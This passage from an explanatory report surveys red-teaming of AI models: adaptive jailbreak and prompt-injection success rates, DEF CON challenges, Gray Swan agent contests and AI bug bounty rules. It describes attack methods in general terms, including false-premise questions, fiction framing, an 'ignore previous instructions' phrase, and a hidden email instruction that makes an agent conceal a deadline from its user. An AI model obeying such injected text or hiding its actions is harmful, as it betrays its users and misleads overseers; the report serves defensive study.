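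Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic now uses the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a set of protections against dangerous misuse. They also show that people who submit jailbreaks could corrupt the filter's training data, so a vendor has to check reports before training on them.

### Newer models and checks outside the model

By 2026, many of the attacks in older tests had stopped working on the leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 50,000 attempts using disguised or encoded requests, of which at most 0.2 per cent succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often. Their success rate fell from 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.72 per cent for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1.

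Part of the rise occurred because Fable 5.1 answered 76.4 per cent of a matched set of adversarial requests, compared with 56.1 per cent for Fable 5. But that did not explain why the success rate of simple one-message persuasion jumped from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent. A vendor that retrains a model for other reasons can thus unintentionally undo an earlier repair, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

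OpenAI has the strongest evidence that training can protect against unfamiliar attacks. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritise some instructions over others, generating new attacks during training, and the model's resistance carried over to attacks it had not seen. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that after automated attacks and retraining on a much larger scale, GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89 per cent of attacks in categories held out of its training, though many attacks still worked. These results fit the earlier lesson from image recognition, since the attacks changed as the model improved.

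Other defences leave the model unchanged and check its inputs, its outputs or the actions an agent is about to take. Adaptive attacks beat all four trained filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but two other outside checks have held up better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates Progent, which applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. Standard attacks on it succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and an adaptive one 2.6 per cent. The researchers called the contrast with model-based defences suggestive rather than conclusive, because they had tried only one hand-made adaptive attack. A more persistent attacker might find a gap in the rules.

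*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes longer campaigns of 500 rounds each that tried to make models leak protected information. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed. A filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, but a leak of specific information is probably easier to recognise than, say, harmful advice. Like KataGo's passing rule, such a filter works best when the vendor can state exactly what must never happen.

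Tighter control can also make a product less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that selected attacks from an existing benchmark all failed against a recent model with no defence, but newly written attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time. CaMeL, a design that restricts how an agent can use untrusted text, cut this to 2.5 per cent, but the agent's usefulness score was only 27.5 per cent. PromptArmor, a filter, allowed 7.5 per cent of attacks and kept usefulness at 90 per cent. MELON gave no benefit, with attacks succeeding 20 per cent of the time.

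### Attackers with limited tries, money and knowledge

Against a real product, an attacker may have only a few tries before the vendor notices. In the campaigns to leak information, the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds. A vendor that could recognise the early failed attempts and close the account would have stopped those attacks. Stopping attacks this way is harder with indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on their own account before sending a single malicious email.

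Google DeepMind has measured how an attacker's persistence and skill affect a model's resistance to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents share notes while attacking various models in 100 invented scenarios. The newest model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 97 to 100 per cent of attacks by weaker models within 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, resistance fell to 87 per cent within 150 tries and 66 per cent within the full budget of up to 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted only 10 per cent at the full budget, and three models with downloadable weights resisted 1 per cent each.

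A repair that looks adequate now could therefore fail when better attacking models become available, even if the repaired product stays the same. The agents in this experiment didn't have to be trained for each new attack, so money is less of an obstacle than it was for KataGo's attackers, who had to train a program each time.

The main experiment probably exaggerates the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers turned off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The attacker's goal was also usually a harmless but irrelevant action, which a model might be less likely to refuse than a theft. In a smaller test with the protections on, the researchers used GLM-5.3, another company's model, as the attacker and broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The two tests used different scenarios and budgets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement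 came from the protections.

A limit on tries also protects less when attackers can learn from earlier successes. When the strongest attacker started with no saved strategies and could not save new ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35 per cent of attacks within 150 tries. When the attacker could save what worked in one scenario and reuse it in later ones, resistance fell to 5 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues note that most developers of adaptive attacks keep their code or attacking models private for fear of misuse. This slows attackers who would copy them, but also makes it hard for others to check whether a vendor's repair works.

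## Public red-teaming events at DEF CON and in prize contests

Academic and company researchers carried out most of the tests described so far, but members of the public now do similar work, called red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail as an adversary would. At DEF CON, an annual hacking convention, visitors attacked language models from eight companies in 2023 and reported flaws in one open model, OLMo, in 2024. Gray Swan, a security company, runs online contests with prizes for attacking AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a browser or mailbox. Participants in these events have found tens of thousands of successful attacks, but the clearest change linked to a particular finding is an addition to OLMo's documentation.

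### Eight companies' models in 2023

The companies almost did not take part, according to *Generative Red Team Recap* by AI Village, the group that hosts AI events at DEF CON. A few vendors had shown interest in 2022, but they lost it after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and users began posting its failures online without warning the company first. The organisers gave up in January 2023, but a trial with college students in March and support from the White House's science office brought the companies back. Under the final agreement, the organisers would hide which company made each model, and disclosure would come six months after the event, through a process similar to the one for CVEs.

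The eight developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges. These included making the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a law or claim to be human. The event therefore covered both flaws that ordinary users might meet and weaknesses that an attacker could use.

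The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702. They therefore succeeded in 42 per cent of submissions but only 15.5 per cent of conversations. Success also depended heavily on the challenge, as these figures from ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* show:

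| What the model had to do | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| Invent a place | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias against a minority group | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

The most reliable approach was to ask a question that contained a false assumption. One contestant's question assumed that Qatar was the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot answered as if this were true. The well-known trick of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

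These attacks are hard to block. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that the most successful requests asked the model to follow a script or play along with an idea, for instance by writing a story or a poem. The event's report concluded that "it is hard to distinguish an attack from acceptable use". Vendors could not reject every request for fiction the way OpenAI could reject endlessly repeated words, which few customers would miss.

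### What happened to the 2023 findings

The organisers published their report on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. An Associated Press article in Fortune had said the report was expected in February and warned that fixing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars. The companies said at the time that they would use the data to make their systems safer, according to KVCR's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023).

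The delay resembled coordinated disclosure, but the report was much less specific than an advisory like curl's. The DEF CON data did not show which vendor's model had given each answer, so outsiders could not check later whether the vendor of a failing model had repaired it. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the report, adds that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safety layers.

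Neither AI Village's account nor the parts of the report that OODA Loop reprinted describe a fix to any model. The companies may still have used the conversations, and the organisers suggested that vendors treat them as a benchmark. But a good score against old attacks would be weak evidence that a model can resist new ones, as it was for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

The format probably made repair less likely too. AI Village contrasts it with the live hacking events that DEF CON has held for medical devices, where participants look for any weakness and report it to the manufacturer immediately so that work on a fix can begin. The 2023 event was a capture-the-flag contest, in which people earn points for completing set tasks. This suited beginners, who could choose tasks at their own level, but it steered everyone towards kinds of failure that the organisers had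 already thought of. One task was to reproduce a known prompt injection.

### Reporting flaws in OLMo in 2024

Participants in the 2024 event tested a named model, OLMo, and its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, judged their reports on the spot. In two days, 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's review of the convention for policymakers, gives the total as $7,850, paid to 48 people.

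The judges needed a statement of how OLMo should behave before they could call a behaviour a flaw. They used its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers wrote a new card for the event and filled it with claims that OLMo could not meet, so that participants would have plenty to disprove. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by one of the winners, cites one such claim, that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

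Judges assessed each report on three criteria: significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported the claim), and consistency (whether the behaviour contradicted the model card).

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. The judges made quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because a report gave a single example of a well-known failure. The event's software recorded every request and answer, so participants could not submit the failures and leave out the successes. The judges still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

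### Why single jailbreaks stopped qualifying

Most reports described attempts to get harmful answers from OLMo despite its safeguards, and many consisted of one successful jailbreak. In ordinary security work, one working exploit is enough to prove a vulnerability. But OLMo's developers had not promised in its model card that it would refuse every harmful request, so a single harmful answer did not contradict the card.

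A small sample is not much better evidence that OLMo falls short of its promised refusal rate. Suppose a participant asks 20 toxic questions and OLMo answers two, so it refuses 90 per cent instead of the promised 95. If the true rate were 95 per cent and the attempts were independent, OLMo would still answer two or more questions about 26 per cent of the time. If it answered 40 questions out of 400, the refusal rate would again be 90 per cent, but the chance of at least that many answers would be less than 1 in 10,000.

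During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small payments kept participants interested, but people could produce single jailbreaks in large numbers and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the day. After that, a jailbreak had to demonstrate a more general failure to earn the $500. The winner recalls that this required hundreds of samples, and that the judges also began to insist on English because they had trouble grading answers in Japanese or Korean.

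One participant, a security engineer, objected when the judges rejected his single jailbreaks, was happier when they began paying $50 for them, and objected again when the payments stopped. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors keep a small reward for single examples but limit how many they pay for.

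The stricter rule works well for claims about averages. It is less suitable for harms where one answer could be disastrous, because a rare jailbreak might matter a great deal even if the model card's percentage were correct. Anthropic and OpenAI have run contests aimed at that danger, which reward universal jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests.

It is also unclear how small a group a participant may single out from an average. In their account, the winner asks whether the card would need a correction if OLMo refused only 90 per cent of toxic questions about left-handed people. Someone who tested enough small groups would eventually find one that looked bad by chance.

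### A filter that only asked for a refusal

While reviewing the reports, the judges discovered a problem with the event's set-up. OLMo worked alongside WildGuard, a separate model that was supposed to catch harmful requests and answers. When WildGuard caught one, the software sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still answer. This was more permissive than the judges had expected, and it made jailbreaks easier. The participants did not know the software worked this way.

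Unlike most of the others, this flaw had an obvious repair in ordinary code, which was to return a fixed refusal whenever the filter found something. McGregor and colleagues do not report whether anyone made that change.

The discovery also makes the reports harder to interpret, since the vast majority concerned filtering. A successful jailbreak might have exposed a weakness in OLMo, in WildGuard or only in how the organisers had connected them. Someone who downloads OLMo and connects it to a filter differently could get quite different results. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system rather than the model alone.

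### Correcting the documentation instead of the model

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who wrote the winner's account. He noticed that the model card advertised a wide range of uses and did not exclude legal advice. When he asked OLMo about nonexistent laws, including an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, it described them as if they were real. He submitted eight such questions with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20, so he submitted 12 more.

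The Allen Institute responded by adding a warning to OLMo's model card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional. Other OLMo documentation had already ruled out legal advice, but participants had not seen it. The report had therefore exposed a mismatch between the model card and the other documentation, as well as a fault in the model.

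The rules led naturally to a change in the documentation because they treated a flaw as a contradiction between the model and its card, which the developer could remove by changing either one. The judges had to decide which changes the documentation needed, and they could revise the card during the event. Stopping OLMo from inventing laws would probably have required further training or a new filter, and might still have failed.

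McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat a known kind of accident, in which lawyers file court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. This is plausible for a developer who reads the card before building a legal service, but less so for a member of the public who uses a product built on OLMo and never sees the card. Editing the card also did not make OLMo less likely to invent a law, and the paper reports no test of whether the warning changed anyone's behaviour.

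A stronger version of the same remedy would change how developers define a model's supported uses in the card. Developers now tend to present a model as good for almost everything and exclude a use after someone shows that it is unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues call denylisting. Under the alternative, allowlisting, the developer names the uses it supports and treats everything else as unsupported. OLMo's developer would then need evidence that the model gave sound legal advice before listing that use, instead of waiting for a hacker to show that it didn't. This would be a large change for companies whose main selling point is that their models can do almost anything, and McGregor and colleagues expect a mixture of the two approaches to work best. They also suggest that a developer who lacks the expertise to judge reports about a use should prohibit that use and make the model refuse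 it.

The participants also found jailbreaks that OLMo's safety team had not known about. The paper says the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard "will benefit" from these reports, but this is a plan and does not confirm that anything was fixed.

### Gray Swan's agent contests

Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. At first the targets were chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day. Later contests targeted agents working in simulated environments, where an attack could make the agent do something harmful as well as say something harmful.

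*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) gives detailed results from a contest held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) does the same for a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads.

| | Agent contest, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection contest |
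|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In one scenario from the 2025 contest, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's file. Automated judges ruled on each attempt, and experts at government AI institutes handled appeals. Participants broke every model in every kind of scenario, though Claude models resisted best. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks.

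The second contest was harder because the agent also had to hide what it had done. In one example, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

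The results of the two contests don't show whether agents became safer between them. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the first and 3.2 per cent in the second, but the second excluded direct attacks and required concealment. Zou and colleagues calculate their published rates per session, so their 27.1 per cent rate is not comparable with the per-attempt rates in the later paper.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives attackers many chances, so even a rate of 0.5 per cent could matter.

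Both papers found that more capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Differences between companies' training methods seem to matter more. A vendor therefore can't assume that making its next model more capable will fix the problem.

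### Attacks that work on several companies' models

Many of the attacks worked on more than one product. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attempt per scenario caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and for most models ten attempts caused one in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

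Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, whereas attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The researchers suspect that the models share a weakness, perhaps from the way companies train them to follow instructions, and they call for defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do.

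An attack that works on the strongest model probably also works on its competitors, so reporting it to one company is not enough. If that company fixes the problem and then publishes the details, it could endanger people who use the other models. For this reason, Gray Swan publicly released only the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model.

Participants also showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, whereas growth should have slowed if participants were using up a small set of weaknesses. The steady growth does not mean that they kept finding new weaknesses, however, because they could apply one good idea to many scenarios.

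### What the sponsors received

The AI companies that sponsored these contests received more of the attack data than the public did. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and gave government institutes in the UK and US the full set. A company could use those attacks to train its model or to retest it after making changes.

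When the researchers re-ran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks did not always work again. At least half succeeded again on the more resistant Claude and GPT models. A single failed attempt after a patch would therefore be weak evidence that the company had fixed the problem.

Some evidence suggests that newer models resist the old attacks better. The selected attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. But nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison also does not show whether Google had trained on contest data or improved the model in some other way, so it cannot establish that sharing the attacks led to a repair.

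Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios, so that companies can't do well by only preparing for old ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an AI developer that sponsors the contests, lists five further rounds up to August 2026. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI and new scenarios every week until 2 November. According to Reflection AI, participants attack complete agent products, including the software that connects a model to its tools. These are closer to what customers use, which should avoid some of the confusion over OLMo and its filter. Kahn's article appeared on the opening day, before any results.

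### Finding flaws without fixing them

The sharpest criticism of these events came from DEF CON itself. The Almanack's chapter on the 2024 event is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" and includes the complaint that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". By contrast, the next chapter describes a separate competition at the same convention, in which a team from Georgia Tech used AI to find an unknown bug in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers, unlike those of a language model, had faulty code to correct, and they fixed the bug in less than a week.

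Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village and ran both DEF CON events, argues more specifically in the same chapter that red teaming, unlike ordinary evaluation, looks for problems that people don't already know about. But nobody can tell whether an unexpected behaviour is a flaw unless the developer has stated what the model is for, and Cattell thinks most model cards do this badly. He even says that public red teaming of an AI model is currently impossible.

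Cattell wants developers to state each model's permitted uses and restrictions, agree on standard formats for evaluations, and run permanent disclosure programmes in which outsiders can challenge the evaluations as well as the model. His example is US medical device regulation, which he describes as vague about testing before release but detailed about how manufacturers must handle reports afterwards. He wants any successful attack to be "expensive and short lived". An annual event could make attacks more expensive, but it can't do much to limit how long they keep working. That depends on companies receiving and acting on reports all year, which the standing bounty programmes are supposed to ensure.

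In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON in 2023. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold its model. Developers often gave few details of what they had changed, so it was hard to judge whether they had dealt with the risks. Examples of the harmful behaviour were public in only half of the cases.

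Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming can become "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer, when it is treated as an answer to every concern that regulators raise. A US executive order of October 2023 had just made red teaming central to AI policy without settling what it should involve or who should act on the results. They still think red teaming is worth doing, and report that it exposed problems that more systematic methods had missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. Their criticism of the missing details fits the 2023 event well but the 2024 event less well, because the Allen Institute published both the complaint and its response.

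Feffer and colleagues also point out that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend holding back a product. Outside testers, including participants in public contests, may recommend it but have no power to make it happen. Feffer and colleagues therefore propose that, as well as planning the testing, organisers decide who will carry out repairs, how anyone will know if they worked, and what will hold the responsible people to account.

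### The organisers' case for public testing

Organisers defend these events partly by pointing to the range of people who take part. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the 2023 challenges, told ITPro Today that the public brings more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. The 2023 participants included 220 students from 18 US states. The highest earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

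The results give this argument some support. Chowdhury concluded from the 2023 findings that companies should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' mistakes. A security specialist looking for clever attacks might have missed this. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, quotes a practitioner who complained that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

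Singh and colleagues also see value in what participants learn about how AI systems fail, whether or not a company fixes anything. Their main reservation is that the public gets a say only after a company has built the system. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot should not give legal advice at all can show that its advice is bad, but has no part in deciding whether the company offers that advice.

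Unlike the 2023 event, the later contests name the models, so the public can compare them. A business choosing between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could see that attacks had succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such comparisons give companies whose models did worse a reason to improve. The exact figures need some caution, however, because participants did not divide their efforts evenly between models.

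The contests' effect on the robustness of models is harder to judge. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. He is in a good position to know, but his company sells testing to those companies. It is reasonable to think the contests helped, since training seems to protect models best when the attacks keep changing, and repeated contests supply new ones. But greater robustness makes it harder for the public to take part. Fredrikson said that setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to its platform to bring in new people.

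## Bug bounty rules at OpenAI and other AI companies

Many AI companies run bug bounties all year, so researchers can report a flaw without waiting for a contest. The rules affect which flaws people look for, since few researchers can spend weeks on something outside a programme's scope. The large AI companies pay for flaws that expose data or accounts, and some also pay for prompt injection, in which text from a third party takes control of a product. Their public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks and false or offensive answers, partly because these have no straightforward fix.

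### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023 with a maximum payment of $20,000. Most of the first rewards were between $200 and $300, according to Fortune (2023), and OpenAI took about two hours on average to confirm or reject a report. The programme covered security flaws in OpenAI's products, such as a way into other customers' accounts, but excluded the behaviour of its models, such as ChatGPT giving dangerous instructions.

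OpenAI argued that model issues did not suit a bounty programme because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and that solving them usually took significant research. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of AI companies' disclosure policies, quotes this argument. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI also promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change". That description fits the password bug in curl, but not a jailbreak that OpenAI can address only by retraining a model.

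In practice the distinction was less clear. OpenAI confirmed that Dropbox's findings about repeated tokens were vulnerabilities, even though the block OpenAI quickly introduced left the memorised text in the model.

OpenAI raised its maximum bounty for conventional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Under a policy OpenAI (2025) published that November, jailbreaks and other model behaviour do not receive CVE numbers, and flaws on OpenAI's own servers generally don't either. A researcher can therefore earn a bounty for a flaw in ChatGPT that never appears in the public CVE catalogue.

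### Paying for safety flaws from March 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for flaws that could cause real harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability. The most important addition was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT's browser, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI pays for these attacks if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents taking other harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material.

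The rest of the scope protects OpenAI at least as much as its users. It covers model answers that reveal proprietary information about how the models reason, and ways to get around account bans or controls on automated use. Staff from the two programmes sort reports together and can move them from one programme to the other, so a researcher does not lose out by misjudging whether a flaw counts as safety or security.

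Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, although OpenAI pays for some of the most dangerous ones through private campaigns. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". So, as in 2023, OpenAI's decision to pay for a flaw depends partly on whether it can fix it.

OpenAI pays researchers up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw if they also recommend a clear way to reduce the harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's training or filters, so their most practical recommendations will often be limits on what the product can do, such as requiring it to ask the user before sending an email. David C prefers this kind of safeguard.

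In November 2026 OpenAI raised its bug bounty payments again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

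Pogorelec describes changes only to the security programme. If the safety programme's maximum reward is still $7,500, the top security reward is about 23 times as large. Someone who can do both kinds of work has a strong financial reason to choose security, even though a hijacked agent could leak the same private documents as a conventional break-in.

### What the 50 per cent rule leaves out

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward a private document in 5 per cent of attempts. This attack falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, but the attacker can send the email repeatedly or to other people. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. If OpenAI cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent, the attacker would still have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

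| Success rate per attempt | Meets the 50% rule | Average successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 50 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | No | 5 | 99.4% |
| 0.5% | No | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.05% | No | 0.05 | 5% |

Cutting the rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent is an improvement, because the attacker steals a tenth as many documents on average. But an attacker who needs only one document can restore the 99.4 per cent chance of stealing one by making about 1,000 attempts instead of 100. Whether that is practical depends on how much the attempts cost and whether OpenAI notices them.

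The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. The 5 per cent rate might mean that the attack always works on the one user in 20 who has a particular setting and never works on anyone else. An attacker who sent 100 emails to one randomly chosen user would then have only a 5 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who sent one email to each of 100 randomly chosen users would still have a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor can't tell from the success rate alone which of these situations it faces.

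A threshold makes practical sense because staff can confirm an attack that works 50 per cent of the time in a few attempts, but can easily miss one that works 5 per cent of the time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a failure that appears once in 100 tries as an example of something hard to triage. A threshold also discourages people from running a weak attack hundreds of times and submitting the one conversation in which it worked.

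Ten attempts are enough to distinguish an attack with a 50 per cent success rate from one with a 5 per cent rate, but not to settle borderline cases. An attack with a true rate of 5 per cent would succeed five or more times in fewer than one in 10,000 ten-attempt tests. One with a true rate of 40 per cent would do so in 37 per cent of tests, while one with a true rate of 50 per cent would succeed fewer than five times in 38 per cent. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many attempts it requires, so a researcher whose attack is near the threshold would be wise to submit many more than ten.

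The rule helps OpenAI decide which reports to review, but it is a poor test of whether a fix is adequate. If a patch reduced an attack's success rate from 60 to 40 per cent, the attack would no longer qualify for a reward, but the vulnerability would remain. The rule also gives researchers a reason to make a weak attack more reliable before reporting it, which delays the report and produces a more dangerous exploit. A lower threshold for the most serious harms would reduce these problems, but OpenAI's staff would have to do more testing.

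### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic draw broadly similar lines, although they organise their programmes differently.

| Company | What its standing public programmes pay for | What they exclude | Where other reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, reliable prompt injection against agents, leaks of proprietary information | Jailbreaks and most breaches of content rules | Occasional private programmes for certain harms |
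| Google | Harmful actions, data theft, help with phishing and model theft through AI products | Problems with the content of answers | Separate reporting channels |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A separate email address, and a separate programme for universal jailbreaks |

Google's (2023) first bug bounty rules for AI products excluded harms that people could already cause with other tools. They also excluded answers that appeared to contain copyrighted text, and Google directed reports of these to a dedicated channel. Under those rules, the later extraction of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have been sent to that channel and earned no bounty.

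Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact on other people is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks.

Duplicates are a real difficulty, because a bounty programme could count the 63 nearly identical attacks from Gray Swan's contest as anything from one flaw to 63. The argument that harm stays within a user's own session is weaker. That is reasonable for rude jokes, but someone who obtains weapon instructions in their own session may use them against others. Invitation-only programmes for universal jailbreaks try to address this danger.

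Google originally handled AI reports under its programme for abuse risks, meaning product features that people can misuse. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, security vulnerabilities need a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google prefers to add protections against large-scale misuse rather than remove the feature. In October 2025, Google moved AI products into their own programme, which made the scope and payments clearer, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

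Google's new programme covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, with rewards of up to $20,000 in flagship products and $15,000 in standard ones, SecurityWeek reports. Multipliers for good reports can raise the maximum to $30,000. Because these payments depend on what happens to the victim, Google can reward a prompt injection that alters someone's data without treating every successful trick as a vulnerability.

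Microsoft also publishes separate severity ratings for flaws in AI systems. Of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied, Microsoft changed its AI rules most often, mainly to refine how it sets rewards. One type of flaw it describes is an input that makes a model give a highly unexpected answer "deterministic[ally]", or every time. Read literally, that would require more consistency than OpenAI's 50 per cent.

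Anthropic's public bounty, in the version dated 7 May 2026, covers only infrastructure and code. Anthropic gives no reason in the rules for excluding model behaviour, but still asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety issues, with enough detail to reproduce them. It promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but asks them not to disclose a flaw until it has given written confirmation.

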